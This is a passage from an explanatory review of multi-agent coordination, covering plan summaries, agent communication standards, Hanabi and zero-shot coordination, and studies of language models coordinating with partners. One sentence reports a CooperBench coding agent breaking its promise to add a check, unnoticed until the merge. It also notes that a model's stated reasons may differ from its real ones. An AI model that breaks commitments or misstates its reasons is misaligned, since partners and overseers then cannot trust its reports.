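The computing time grows so quickly because of the number of possible schedules. If each plan has *b* subplans, there are $b^i$ steps at level *i* of the tree, and the number of schedules to consider grows as $k^{b^i}$ for some constant *k*. With $k = 2$ and $b = 3$, that is 8 schedules at level 1 and about 134 million at level 3. For a tree of depth *d*, an agreement at level *i* therefore reduces the search by a factor on the order of

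$$k^{\,b^d - b^i}$$

This saving is doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth. Computing the summaries takes little time by comparison. In the worst case, that time grows with the square of the number of conditions in the whole tree.

Summaries speed up the search if a solution exists above the level of individual actions, if the summaries get smaller towards the top of the plan hierarchy, or if an agent's options differ in how many conflicts they cause. If none of these is true, summaries only add work.

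Clement and colleagues tested these predictions on two more kinds of problem. In the first, transports had to evacuate people from several locations along single-lane routes without colliding. In one case, the summaries showed that the transports could safely go one after another, but that plan took 16 steps, while the best plan took seven. On most of the problems, a search guided by summaries examined between a tenth and a hundredth as many partial plans as two established methods that don't resolve conflicts at abstract levels.

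Within a fixed search limit, the summary-based method found the best plan for 13 of the 24 problems, compared with 12 for one established method and three for the other. In this test, summaries mainly saved effort on problems that the better of the established methods could also solve.

The second problem involved two to five simulated Mars rovers that shared narrow paths and a radio channel. When the radio channel was the only constraint, summaries let the planner solve the problems almost at once, because the radio needs for all of a rover's movements merged into a single entry. When the paths were the only constraint, there was little to merge. Summaries still helped in most cases, but they made the planner notably slower in many others, where it had to work through the details anyway.

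Communication time follows a similar pattern. In the factory, sending summaries for one task at a time took nine messages and 8,708 bytes. Sending everything at once took three messages and 16,268 bytes, and was usually faster because there was less waiting. With larger plans, sending everything at once can be slower. Clement and colleagues consider trees ten levels deep, with three subplans per plan and a solution at level 5. If each message takes a second to arrive and the channel carries 100 kilobytes a second, their formula gives about 41 minutes for sending everything at once, six minutes for one task at a time, and 40 seconds for two levels at a time.

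Agents can also get some of these benefits from cruder summaries. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) describes a planner that used only a list of the conditions each task mentions. The planner looked first at tasks that might enable or block others, which significantly reduced how often it had to undo a decision. But such a list can't show that two plans are safe together, so the agents still have to work out the details before they act.

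Even a full summary misses any condition that nobody has written down for the leaves. In the price example, A's plan would have needed to include the condition that the cached price matches the database, and B's would have needed to include the fact that its function could break that condition. Factory planners come with lists of such conditions. Coding agents normally don't, so they have to notice a condition themselves before they can report it.

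### What a message means

The factory managers can use each other's summaries because one research team defined every term. Agents from different developers need a common language, and in the 1990s several groups tried to standardise one. They drew on speech act theory, which treats speaking as an action such as asking or promising, and separated the type of a message from its content. For example, an agent can inform another that a door is open, request that it be open or promise that it will be.

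The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA (2002)), a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, lists the types of message that agents can send. There are 22 types, according to *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, a summary of the FIPA documents. The standard defines each type by the conditions under which an agent may send it and the effect the sender intends, both stated in terms of beliefs, intentions and uncertainty. For example, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes it and does not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender intends the receiver to believe it too.

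Definitions of this kind go back to Cohen and Perrault (1979), whose definition of a request appears in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013). The speaker must believe that the hearer can do the action, believe that the hearer believes this too, and want the action done. Afterwards, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it wants the action done, but the definition doesn't require the hearer to agree to do it.

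Supporters of this approach wanted agents that could work out how to respond without following a script. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which proposed a language called ARCOL, argued that an agent able to reason about communication and cooperation could hold flexible conversations, and that developers could add a new service without specifying how it relates to every existing one. Suppose an agent is asked to deliver a box to a place it can't reach. If the message means that the sender wants the box there, the agent has a reason to offer the nearest place it can reach. A script would have to provide for that case in advance.

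Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, pointed out that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate with each other. He objected to basing a standard on mental states such as beliefs and intentions, because these are internal to the agent. An agent that informs another of something it doesn't believe breaks such a standard, but nobody can establish this from outside. In a later paper, Singh added that in most applications the agents are independent and differently built, so there is no uniform way to determine what they believe or intend. Some may contain nothing that clearly counts as a belief.

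Singh proposed that messages should instead create public *commitments* from one agent to another. In an example from FIPA (2000), agent J agrees to deliver a box to a certain location for agent I. Under the mental definition, J's reply gives information about J's intentions, whereas under Singh's it commits J to making the delivery. Anyone who has the messages and can see the location can check whether J has kept this commitment, whatever program J runs on.

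Commitments also make it easier to add message types. In their slides *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) argue that one fixed meaning for each message type rarely suits a particular application, so developers add further meanings and leave them undocumented. With commitments, the developers of a delivery service could define their own "accept order" message by stating what the sender owes and to whom. Other developers could then implement it without knowing how the service's agents reason.

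Singh's objection has some support in practice. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a platform for building agents that use FIPA's language, did not explicitly account for the messages' meaning. Agents could therefore exchange messages in FIPA's format without any check against FIPA's definitions. The format also doesn't depend on those definitions. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* keeps an existing list of message types and redefines them in terms of the agents' social state.

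The mental definitions make more sense when one team builds all the agents and wants them to help each other. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, traces the emphasis on mental concepts to AI research that assumed cooperation, in which a program tries to work out what a user wants and the user wants its help. When agents cooperate, each can take a partner's messages as sincere and use them to predict what the partner will do. A commitment is less useful for prediction because it establishes what J owes but not whether J will deliver. This limitation also matters when agents with different interests make promises.

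Commitments also depend on the receiver being able to see the result. In *CooperBench*, when an agent broke its promise to add a check, its partner could not see that the check was missing until the merge.

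## Hanabi: cooperating through actions that partners must interpret

Players in the card game Hanabi also form a team, but they can tell each other very little, whereas the factory managers could share as much of their plans as they liked. Hanabi players have to work out much of what their partners know and intend from how they play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) dates the first published programs for the game to 2015, and the game has since become a standard test of coordination between agents.

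Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5, which makes 50 cards. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and must point out every matching card in one partner's hand. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gives the example "These two cards are your only 3s". Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and each discard recovers one. Playing a card out of order loses the team one of its three lives. Everyone sees every action, and the rules allow no other communication.

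The score is the sum of the highest cards on the five stacks, so the maximum is 25. Many researchers give a team 0 if it loses all its lives, but some let it keep the points it had, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

### Deciding without a shared view

Hanabi is an example of a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team whose members see different things and share one goal. At step *t*, the world is in a state $s_t$, which in Hanabi includes every hand and the order of the deck. Agent *i* receives an observation $o_t^i$ that depends on the state, and chooses an action $a_t^i$. The current state and the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and the whole team receives a reward $r_t$.

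An agent can base its choice only on its own history of observations and actions, $\tau_t^i = (o_0^i, a_0^i, \dots, o_t^i)$. Its *policy* $\pi^i(a \mid \tau_t^i)$ gives the probability that it takes action *a* after that history. The problem is to find the policies that give the team the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight.

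*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a fixed number of steps. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For a single agent with partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be easier.

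*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the difference to the lack of a common belief state. A single agent can condense its history into a probability for each possible state and plan from those probabilities. When agent A has a partner B, A's best action after one history depends on what B would do after each history B might have. B's best actions depend in turn on what A would do after its other histories. The team therefore has to choose both policies as a whole. An agent that receives one of two observations at each step can face 2,046 different observation sequences over ten steps. If it has two actions to choose from, it alone has $2^{2046}$ possible policies.

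A channel that made every observation public would turn the team's problem back into a single-agent one. However, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) found that merely adding some communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem it considered. Hanabi players who pooled everything they see would know exactly which cards they hold, but eight hint tokens are too few for that. The complexity results concern the hardest problems of this type and don't show how hard Hanabi itself is.

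### What a hint conveys

Suppose the green stack has reached 1, so the next green card must be a 2, and your partner tells you that one of your cards is green. How likely is it that you can play it? If *x* is the card, the answer depends on the partner's policy:

$$P(x \mid \text{hint}) \propto P(x) \, \pi(\text{hint} \mid x)$$

If the only green card you can see is the 1 on the stack, nine are unaccounted for, and two of them are 2s. If your partner gives hints at random, this hint is equally likely whatever the card's number, so the chance that the card is a 2 is 2/9, or 22%. If your partner is nine times as likely to point out a playable green card as an unplayable one, the chance rises to 72%. If you both follow the convention of hinting only at playable cards, you can be certain. The hint is the same in all three cases, and the extra information comes from what you know about your partner.

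In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call the literal content of a hint *grounded* information. Players can rely on it without trusting each other, because the rules require hints to be true. Any further meaning depends on both players following the same convention. A player who doesn't know the convention misses that meaning, and a player who knows it but isn't sure the partner follows it has no firm reason to rely on that meaning.

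Conventions can also build on each other. Once a hint means "play this card", a player can signal that something else is more urgent by not playing the hinted card.

Early programmers often wrote conventions in by hand. *The Hanabi Challenge* describes a program by Goodman that chose between nine fixed rules and assumed that hinted cards were playable. Later programs learned through reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and adjusts its policy to score higher. The usual method was *self-play*, in which the agents train as a team and play the test games with the same partners. In *cross-play*, the tester pairs agents from separate training runs. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the policies from two runs, the cross-play score is

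$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right]$$

Self-play training rewards any code that both partners share, however arbitrary. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an agent that hinted at one colour to make its partner discard its first card. A separately trained agent read the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Each code worked well with the partner that had learned it.

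### The lever game

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues use a simple game to show why the best policy for a team that trains together can work badly with strangers. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they receive a payoff only if they choose the same one. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

A pair that trains together will settle on one of the levers that pay 1, because there is no reason to accept less. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so another pair may well settle on a different one. If a player from one pair then plays with a player from the other, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. If both chose the 0.9 lever, they would receive 0.9 every time. That lever would be better for strangers even if it paid only 0.12, because it is the only one that both can single out.

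This holds only if the levers have no labels or positions that both players can see. If they were numbered, both players might choose lever 1, much as the couple in the department store look for an obvious meeting place. Both players must also reason this way, since a player who chooses the 0.9 lever gets nothing if the partner chooses another.

Hu and colleagues therefore ask what training rule independent designers should agree on if their agents must later cooperate in games not yet specified. The designers share a general method but no code for any particular game. Researchers call this problem *zero-shot coordination*.

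### Training over a game's symmetries

Other-Play, the rule that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the game's *symmetries*. A symmetry $\phi$ is a way of relabelling the states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Ordinary self-play looks for the policies that maximise $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play looks for those that do best, on average, when a randomly chosen symmetry relabels the partner's policy:

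$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; E_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

In the lever game, suppose an agent always chooses lever 3, which pays 1. A random relabelling moves its partner's choice to any of the nine equal levers, so they match one time in nine and the policy scores 0.11. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same. Always choosing it scores 0.9, so Other-Play selects that policy. In a test with 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed with agents they had not trained with, while agents trained with Other-Play earned 0.9 with both.

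In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of relabelling the five colours (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). During training, the program shuffles the colours separately for each agent at the start of each game. A code in which a red hint means "play your fifth card" stops working, because the partner may see that hint as blue.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version of SAD in which the agents learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which encourages them to rely on grounded information. For each method, they trained 12 two-player agents, using four network designs and three runs of each.

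| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show that SAD agents can hardly play with each other. Training agents in similar ways can partly reduce this problem. One self-play agent, which the researchers picked for its good cross-play, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed.

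Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, with no information about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games in which the team lost all its lives. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

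Other-Play prevents only the codes that depend on a choice between symmetrical options. One of the agents in these experiments used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours does not disrupt that code. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which two agents play a lever game twice and see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Other-Play rates the two policies equally, but an agent that repeats will fail to match a partner that switches.

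The designers must also know the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their alternative doesn't need the symmetries. It trains a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns a broader set of equivalences from the game.

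### Reading past actions as if they were random

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, controls how much an agent may infer from its partner's choices. It starts from a fixed base policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, and produces a new policy $\pi_1$. An agent that follows $\pi_1$ interprets everything that has happened as if all the players had followed $\pi_0$. It then takes the action that is best if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a history $\tau^i$ is therefore

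$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = E_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ gives the probability of each full course of the game, $\tau$, given what agent *i* has seen and assuming that everyone played $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ is random, an agent that receives a "green" hint about a card learns only that the card is green.

Cat & Dog, a small game from the same paper, shows how this works. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, at no penalty. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point.

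Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so when agents from separate pairs play together, they earn 10 half the time and lose 10 the other half, averaging 0. With off-belief learning from a random base policy, Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would be as likely to switch it on for a cat as for a dog. He declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice takes this into account and removes the wall, which is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her, compared with 1 for ending the game and 0.5 for using the light.

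The distinction between past and future actions is essential because if Alice expected Bob's future actions to be random too, she would expect only about 0.17 points from his turn, whatever she showed him. She would therefore end the game for 1 point rather than give up points to remove the wall.

Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for a given base policy and a fixed setting for how random the agent's choices are. Separately trained agents should therefore play the same way, apart from training errors. In Hanabi, agents that started from a random base policy scored 20.92 in self-play without relying on conventions. Self-play agents with private codes score about 24, so the codes add roughly three points for a pair that shares them.

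Repeating the procedure lets agents add conventions in a controlled way. A level 2 agent uses the level 1 policy as its base, so it assumes that its partner chose past actions using that policy. If the partner avoids an action that looks useful, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows of a reason against it. Hu and colleagues report that their agents scored significantly higher in cross-play than agents trained with earlier methods, particularly when the procedure was repeated.

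Later methods have improved on these results. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best zero-shot coordination methods now score above 24, compared with more than 20 for experienced human players.

### How well language models play

These specialised agents learned Hanabi through a huge number of games. A language model can play from a written description, and may have already learned human conventions from its training text. Researchers have also trained small language models on the game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a highest score of 23 for two of these, BERT and DistilBERT, but *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) puts their average score at only about 10.

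In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. They ran ten games for each team size and let teams that lost all their lives keep their points. Three types of prompt gave the models different amounts of help.

| Prompt | What the model received | Result out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
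| Watson | The current position and what hints had directly revealed | Reasoning models generally above 13, others below 10 |
| Sherlock | Also a computed list of what each card could still be, general strategy, and instructions to estimate probabilities | Best reasoning models about 15 to 18 |
| Mycroft | Its own notes from the previous turn instead of the computed list | The four models tested scored about 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than with Sherlock |

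Reasoning models, which write out a long trace before answering, did much better than the rest. The extra material in the Sherlock prompt helped most reasoning models but lowered the scores of nearly all the others, by about four points for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the Mycroft results, models did worse when they had to keep track of the game themselves, which a program can do without error. This shows that some of the difficulty comes from bookkeeping rather than from interpreting a partner.

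Models did not always use the information they had. Ramesh and colleagues gave Grok-3-mini a prompt from *SPIN-Bench* that listed what each card could be, and it scored 14.5 on average. When they removed the list, the average rose to 15.4. When they restored the list and told the model to calculate probabilities from it, the average rose to 16.1. These figures come from ten runs of a single deal, so the differences could be partly chance, but they fit the pattern of models not using information they have.

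Scores also vary widely between studies of the same model. *SPIN-Bench* reported 6 points for DeepSeek R1 in the two-player game, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model's ability to cooperate.

Training on other models' games can help a small model considerably. Ramesh and colleagues had a language model rate the possible moves in games played by OpenAI's o3, then used about 6,000 of the rated examples to train a model with 4 billion parameters. With the Sherlock prompt, its score rose from about 5 to about 12, within roughly three points of o4-mini, a much stronger model. Its success rate also rose from 61% to 73% in a different cooperative game, in which ten agents try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target without seeing each other's guesses. A repeat of that test gave a similar gain.

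### Whether models understand a partner's hints

A low score can result from poor hints, misread hints or careless play. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these causes by asking 14 models to explain themselves during five-player games. The player who gave a hint wrote down the reason for it and predicted how the partner would interpret it. The partner wrote down what it took the hint to mean. Another language model then rated how well these statements matched.

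| Model | Partner's reading matched the hinter's reason (out of 100) | Hinter's prediction matched the partner's reading (out of 100) | Game score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 87 | 68 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 72 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 70 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 21 | 0.9 |

Most models interpreted hints fairly well but were worse at predicting how a partner would interpret the hints they gave. Models that interpreted hints more accurately also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between predicting the partner's interpretation and game score was 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on helping models interpret their partners. But with only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, and more capable models may be better at both explaining hints and playing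 the game.

Llama 3.3 70B interpreted hints almost as well as GPT-4.1 but scored about a quarter as many points, so understanding hints is not enough to play well. The ratings depend on the models' written explanations. If a model's stated reason for a hint was not its actual reason, its partner could match the explanation without having understood the choice.

### When language models assume different conventions

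Teams of identical models may share habits that a mixed team lacks. Ramesh and colleagues therefore put one copy of Grok-3-mini, which averaged 14.9 with the Mycroft prompt, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. In five-player teams, a single Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points, but SAD agents lost almost all their points in cross-play. The mixed-team test covered only one pair of models, and neither is a strong player. Agents that rely mainly on the literal content of hints have few conventions that could conflict, so the result may not hold for better players.

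Hayler and colleagues found more serious clashes in a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers, one life and three hint tokens. Teams of language models scored well below the 7.7 points, out of a maximum of 9, that a reinforcement learning method had reached. Most failures occurred because the players assumed different conventions. Often, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, a rule that human players call the Good Touch Principle, but the player who gave the hint was not following that rule.

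The same problem appeared in Cat & Dog, where it is easier to isolate. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, chose "light on" to mean a cat, even though its reasoning trace included the point that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was a dog. Removing the wall would have guaranteed 5 points.

More capable models do not reliably avoid this mistake. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6–11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at the highest.

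GPT-5.2 did worse when Hayler and colleagues told it that it was playing with an identical copy of itself. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Instead, it switched the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. Two copies of a model could in principle use whichever code they both tend to choose, but most of the models tested didn't choose one consistently. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception and coordinated well with itself.

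The researchers also asked models to write programs that played both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play and −0.51 when the two roles came from different models, the same pattern as in the early Hanabi agents. Many of the programs put the animals and the signals in order and matched first with first, but they often disagreed about the order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". The labels caused trouble here because they suggested two obvious codes, but labels help when they suggest only one. In another small game, nearly all the programs agreed on the same alphabetical code and averaged 9.53 out of 10 across different models, where methods that ignore labels would have scored a safe 8.

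Hayler and colleagues solved Cat & Dog with a short shared instruction to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. All 16 pairings of four models then earned 5 points in every game. The same instruction did not raise scores in the smaller version of Hanabi, where players benefit from conventions. It lowered scores in a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, where players can agree on a code in the early rounds and use it afterward. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the instruction but scored 50 with it, because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

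## Language models that must guess what a partner will do

Hanabi players see every move their partners make, but agents sometimes have to choose at the same moment, with no messages or earlier moves to interpret. Two coding agents face this problem if they start on the same task list at the same time and neither can see which task the other takes.

### Focal points

Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a *focal point*. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match about once in 100 attempts, but people tend to name 1, 50 or 100. The payoffs don't favour these numbers, but they stand out, like an obvious meeting place for the couple in the department store. An option can stand out because it is the only one with or without some property, or because it is the middle,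 largest or smallest.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, participants picked any option they liked, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to coordinate with a partner, where both earned points only if their answers matched. The researchers asked the models each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

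If $n_j$ of *n* participants choose option *j*, and there are *m* options, the normalised coordination index is

$$\text{NCI} = m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The sum is the probability that two participants drawn at random gave the same answer. The index is this probability multiplied by *m* to compare it with random choice, so an index of 2 means answers match twice as often as they would by chance.

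| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, Amsterdam | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People hardly beat chance when they picked freely, but did much better when they tried to match. The models matched almost as often when they picked freely as when they tried to match. These figures are for models from one developer at a time. When Aharon and colleagues combined seven models from three developers, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

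The largest gaps between people and models came on three Nottingham questions with five options each, where random answers would match 20% of the time. When the options were prizes, people trying to coordinate chose money and matched 87% of the time, while the models leaned towards chocolate and matched 54% of the time. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever was listed first. For times of the week, people chose Saturday night, and the models split between two answers.

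Telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised their match rate on the times of the week to 95%, but didn't help with the place names. For those, advice to choose the option most unlike the others led the models to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their match rate was then 57%, almost the same as the 58% for people. But a person who chose Florida still wouldn't match a model that chose Ontario. Mixed groups had this problem more generally. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a coordination index 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

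Longer reasoning did not help either. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B wrote more elaborate justifications and often ended up choosing the first option, which is a good focal point only if both partners see the list in the same order. Models also sometimes relied on less obvious patterns than people did. When guessing which year a partner would choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

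### Do copies reason about each other?

Copies of a model might give the same answer because each predicts what the other will do, or because the same training gave them the same preferences. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated these explanations by changing what they rewarded. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a letter or a city. One group only had to give a valid answer, another had to match a partner's answer, and a third had to give a different answer from their partner's.

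When there was no reason to match, all 16 models agreed with copies of themselves more often than people agreed with each other. This part of the agreement requires no reasoning about a partner. But the models agreed more when rewarded for matching and less when rewarded for differing, so they also adjusted to the task. With a reward for matching, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. With a reward for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

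Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed what they wrote about the partner but, on average, had little effect on the results. In the Cat & Dog game, it made GPT-5.2 do worse. The information would probably have helped more if the models had matched mainly by reasoning that a copy would think as they did. Shared training therefore seems to explain much of their success, along with some adjustment to the task.

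The same similarity is a handicap when agents need to do different things. Two identical agents that see the same information and don't randomise must make the same choice. If there are two options and each agent takes the first with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Randomising works much better with more options. Two agents that each name a random letter of the alphabet will differ 96% of the time.

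Language models are poor at randomising, however. Ballestero and colleagues found that models differed more often if they first wrote a long list of valid answers and then chose one at random. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's text is, also helped models differ but made them worse at matching. Even at extreme temperatures, people were still better than models at differing and worse at matching.

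In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in games where 13 models knew they were playing copies of themselves. On their scale, 0 is the payoff of a standard equilibrium without coordination, 1 is the best joint result and −1 the worst. Several small open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, but above 0 when they had to choose the same one. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better than the small models at choosing different actions, but the researchers did not test these two models in teams of two or three agents. Most of the small models fell below the equilibrium payoff in nearly every type of team game once there were three possible actions.

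### Orders of theory of mind

Agents that rank their options alike can still split the work if they reason about each other to different depths. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, call this depth an agent's order of theory of mind. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and does not consider how it reasons. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts its action and chooses the best response. In general, an order-*k* agent assumes an order-(*k* − 1) partner. If $Q$ is the expected total reward in state *s*, agent *i* with partner *j* chooses

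$$a_i^{(0)} = \arg\max_{a} Q(s, a), \qquad a_i^{(k)} = \arg\max_{a} Q\left(s, a_j^{(k-1)}, a\right) \quad \text{for } k > 0$$

Suppose two coding agents have to write tests and documentation. They would rather split the jobs than both do the same one, but both would prefer to write the tests.

| Agent | Expects its partner to take | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | No prediction | Tests |
| Order 1 | Tests | Documentation |
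| Order 2 | Documentation | Tests |

Two order-0 agents both write the tests, while two order-1 agents both write the documentation because each leaves the tests to the other. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent split the jobs. But an order-0 agent and an order-2 agent both write the tests, because the order-2 agent expects its partner to have reasoned about it and chosen the documentation. Deeper reasoning therefore helps only if it fits the partner's depth.

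Mu and colleagues tested this with fixed-order agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. In a repeated game, two agents chose between options A and B for 15 rounds and earned 5 points each time they chose differently, for a maximum of 75. The agents also had to cross a small grid without blocking each other, and to make soup together in a symmetrical version of Overcooked, a cooking game often used to test coordination. The researchers scored a failed attempt as taking the maximum number of steps.

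| Orders of the two agents | Points in the repeated game | Steps to cross the grid (limit 30) | Steps to deliver soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28–30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6 | 49–51 |

The scores in the repeated game are so extreme partly because the researchers started every game with both agents on the same option and showed each agent only its partner's last choice. Two order-1 agents each predicted that the other would switch, so neither switched in any of the 15 rounds.

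### Estimating a partner's order

An agent doesn't normally know its partner's order, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates it. The agent simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and each predicts the real partner's next action. The agent picks one of these predictions, chooses its best response to it, then sees what the real partner does and records which predictions were wrong.

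The researchers tried two ways to pick a prediction. Follow-the-Leader uses the order that has made the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives each order a starting weight of 1, multiplies that weight by $e^{-1}$ (about 0.37) each time the order makes a mistake, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. If only the order-1 prediction was right in the first round, Hedge picks order 1 with 58% probability in the second round, and orders 0 and 2 with 21% each.

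Both versions scored between 70 and 75 points with partners whose order was fixed. When two adaptive agents played each other, the Follow-the-Leader pair scored 0 while the Hedge pair averaged 64 to 68. Two Follow-the-Leader agents that start in the same position see the same failures and revise their estimates in the same way, so they keep choosing the same option. Hedge's random choices can break this symmetry.

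The adaptive agent's advantage was smaller when partners were less uniform. In Overcooked tests that added a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the two adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps, the reinforcement learning agent averaged 49, and language models with a fixed order averaged 56 to 65. In another version of the repeated game with three options instead of two and a higher temperature, pairs with mismatched orders scored 35 to 66 points, and the scores of pairs with suitable orders fell to between 47 and 74. With three options, each choice by the partner leaves two good responses, so an agent can be wrong about its partner and still succeed.

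### Watching a partner instead of predicting it

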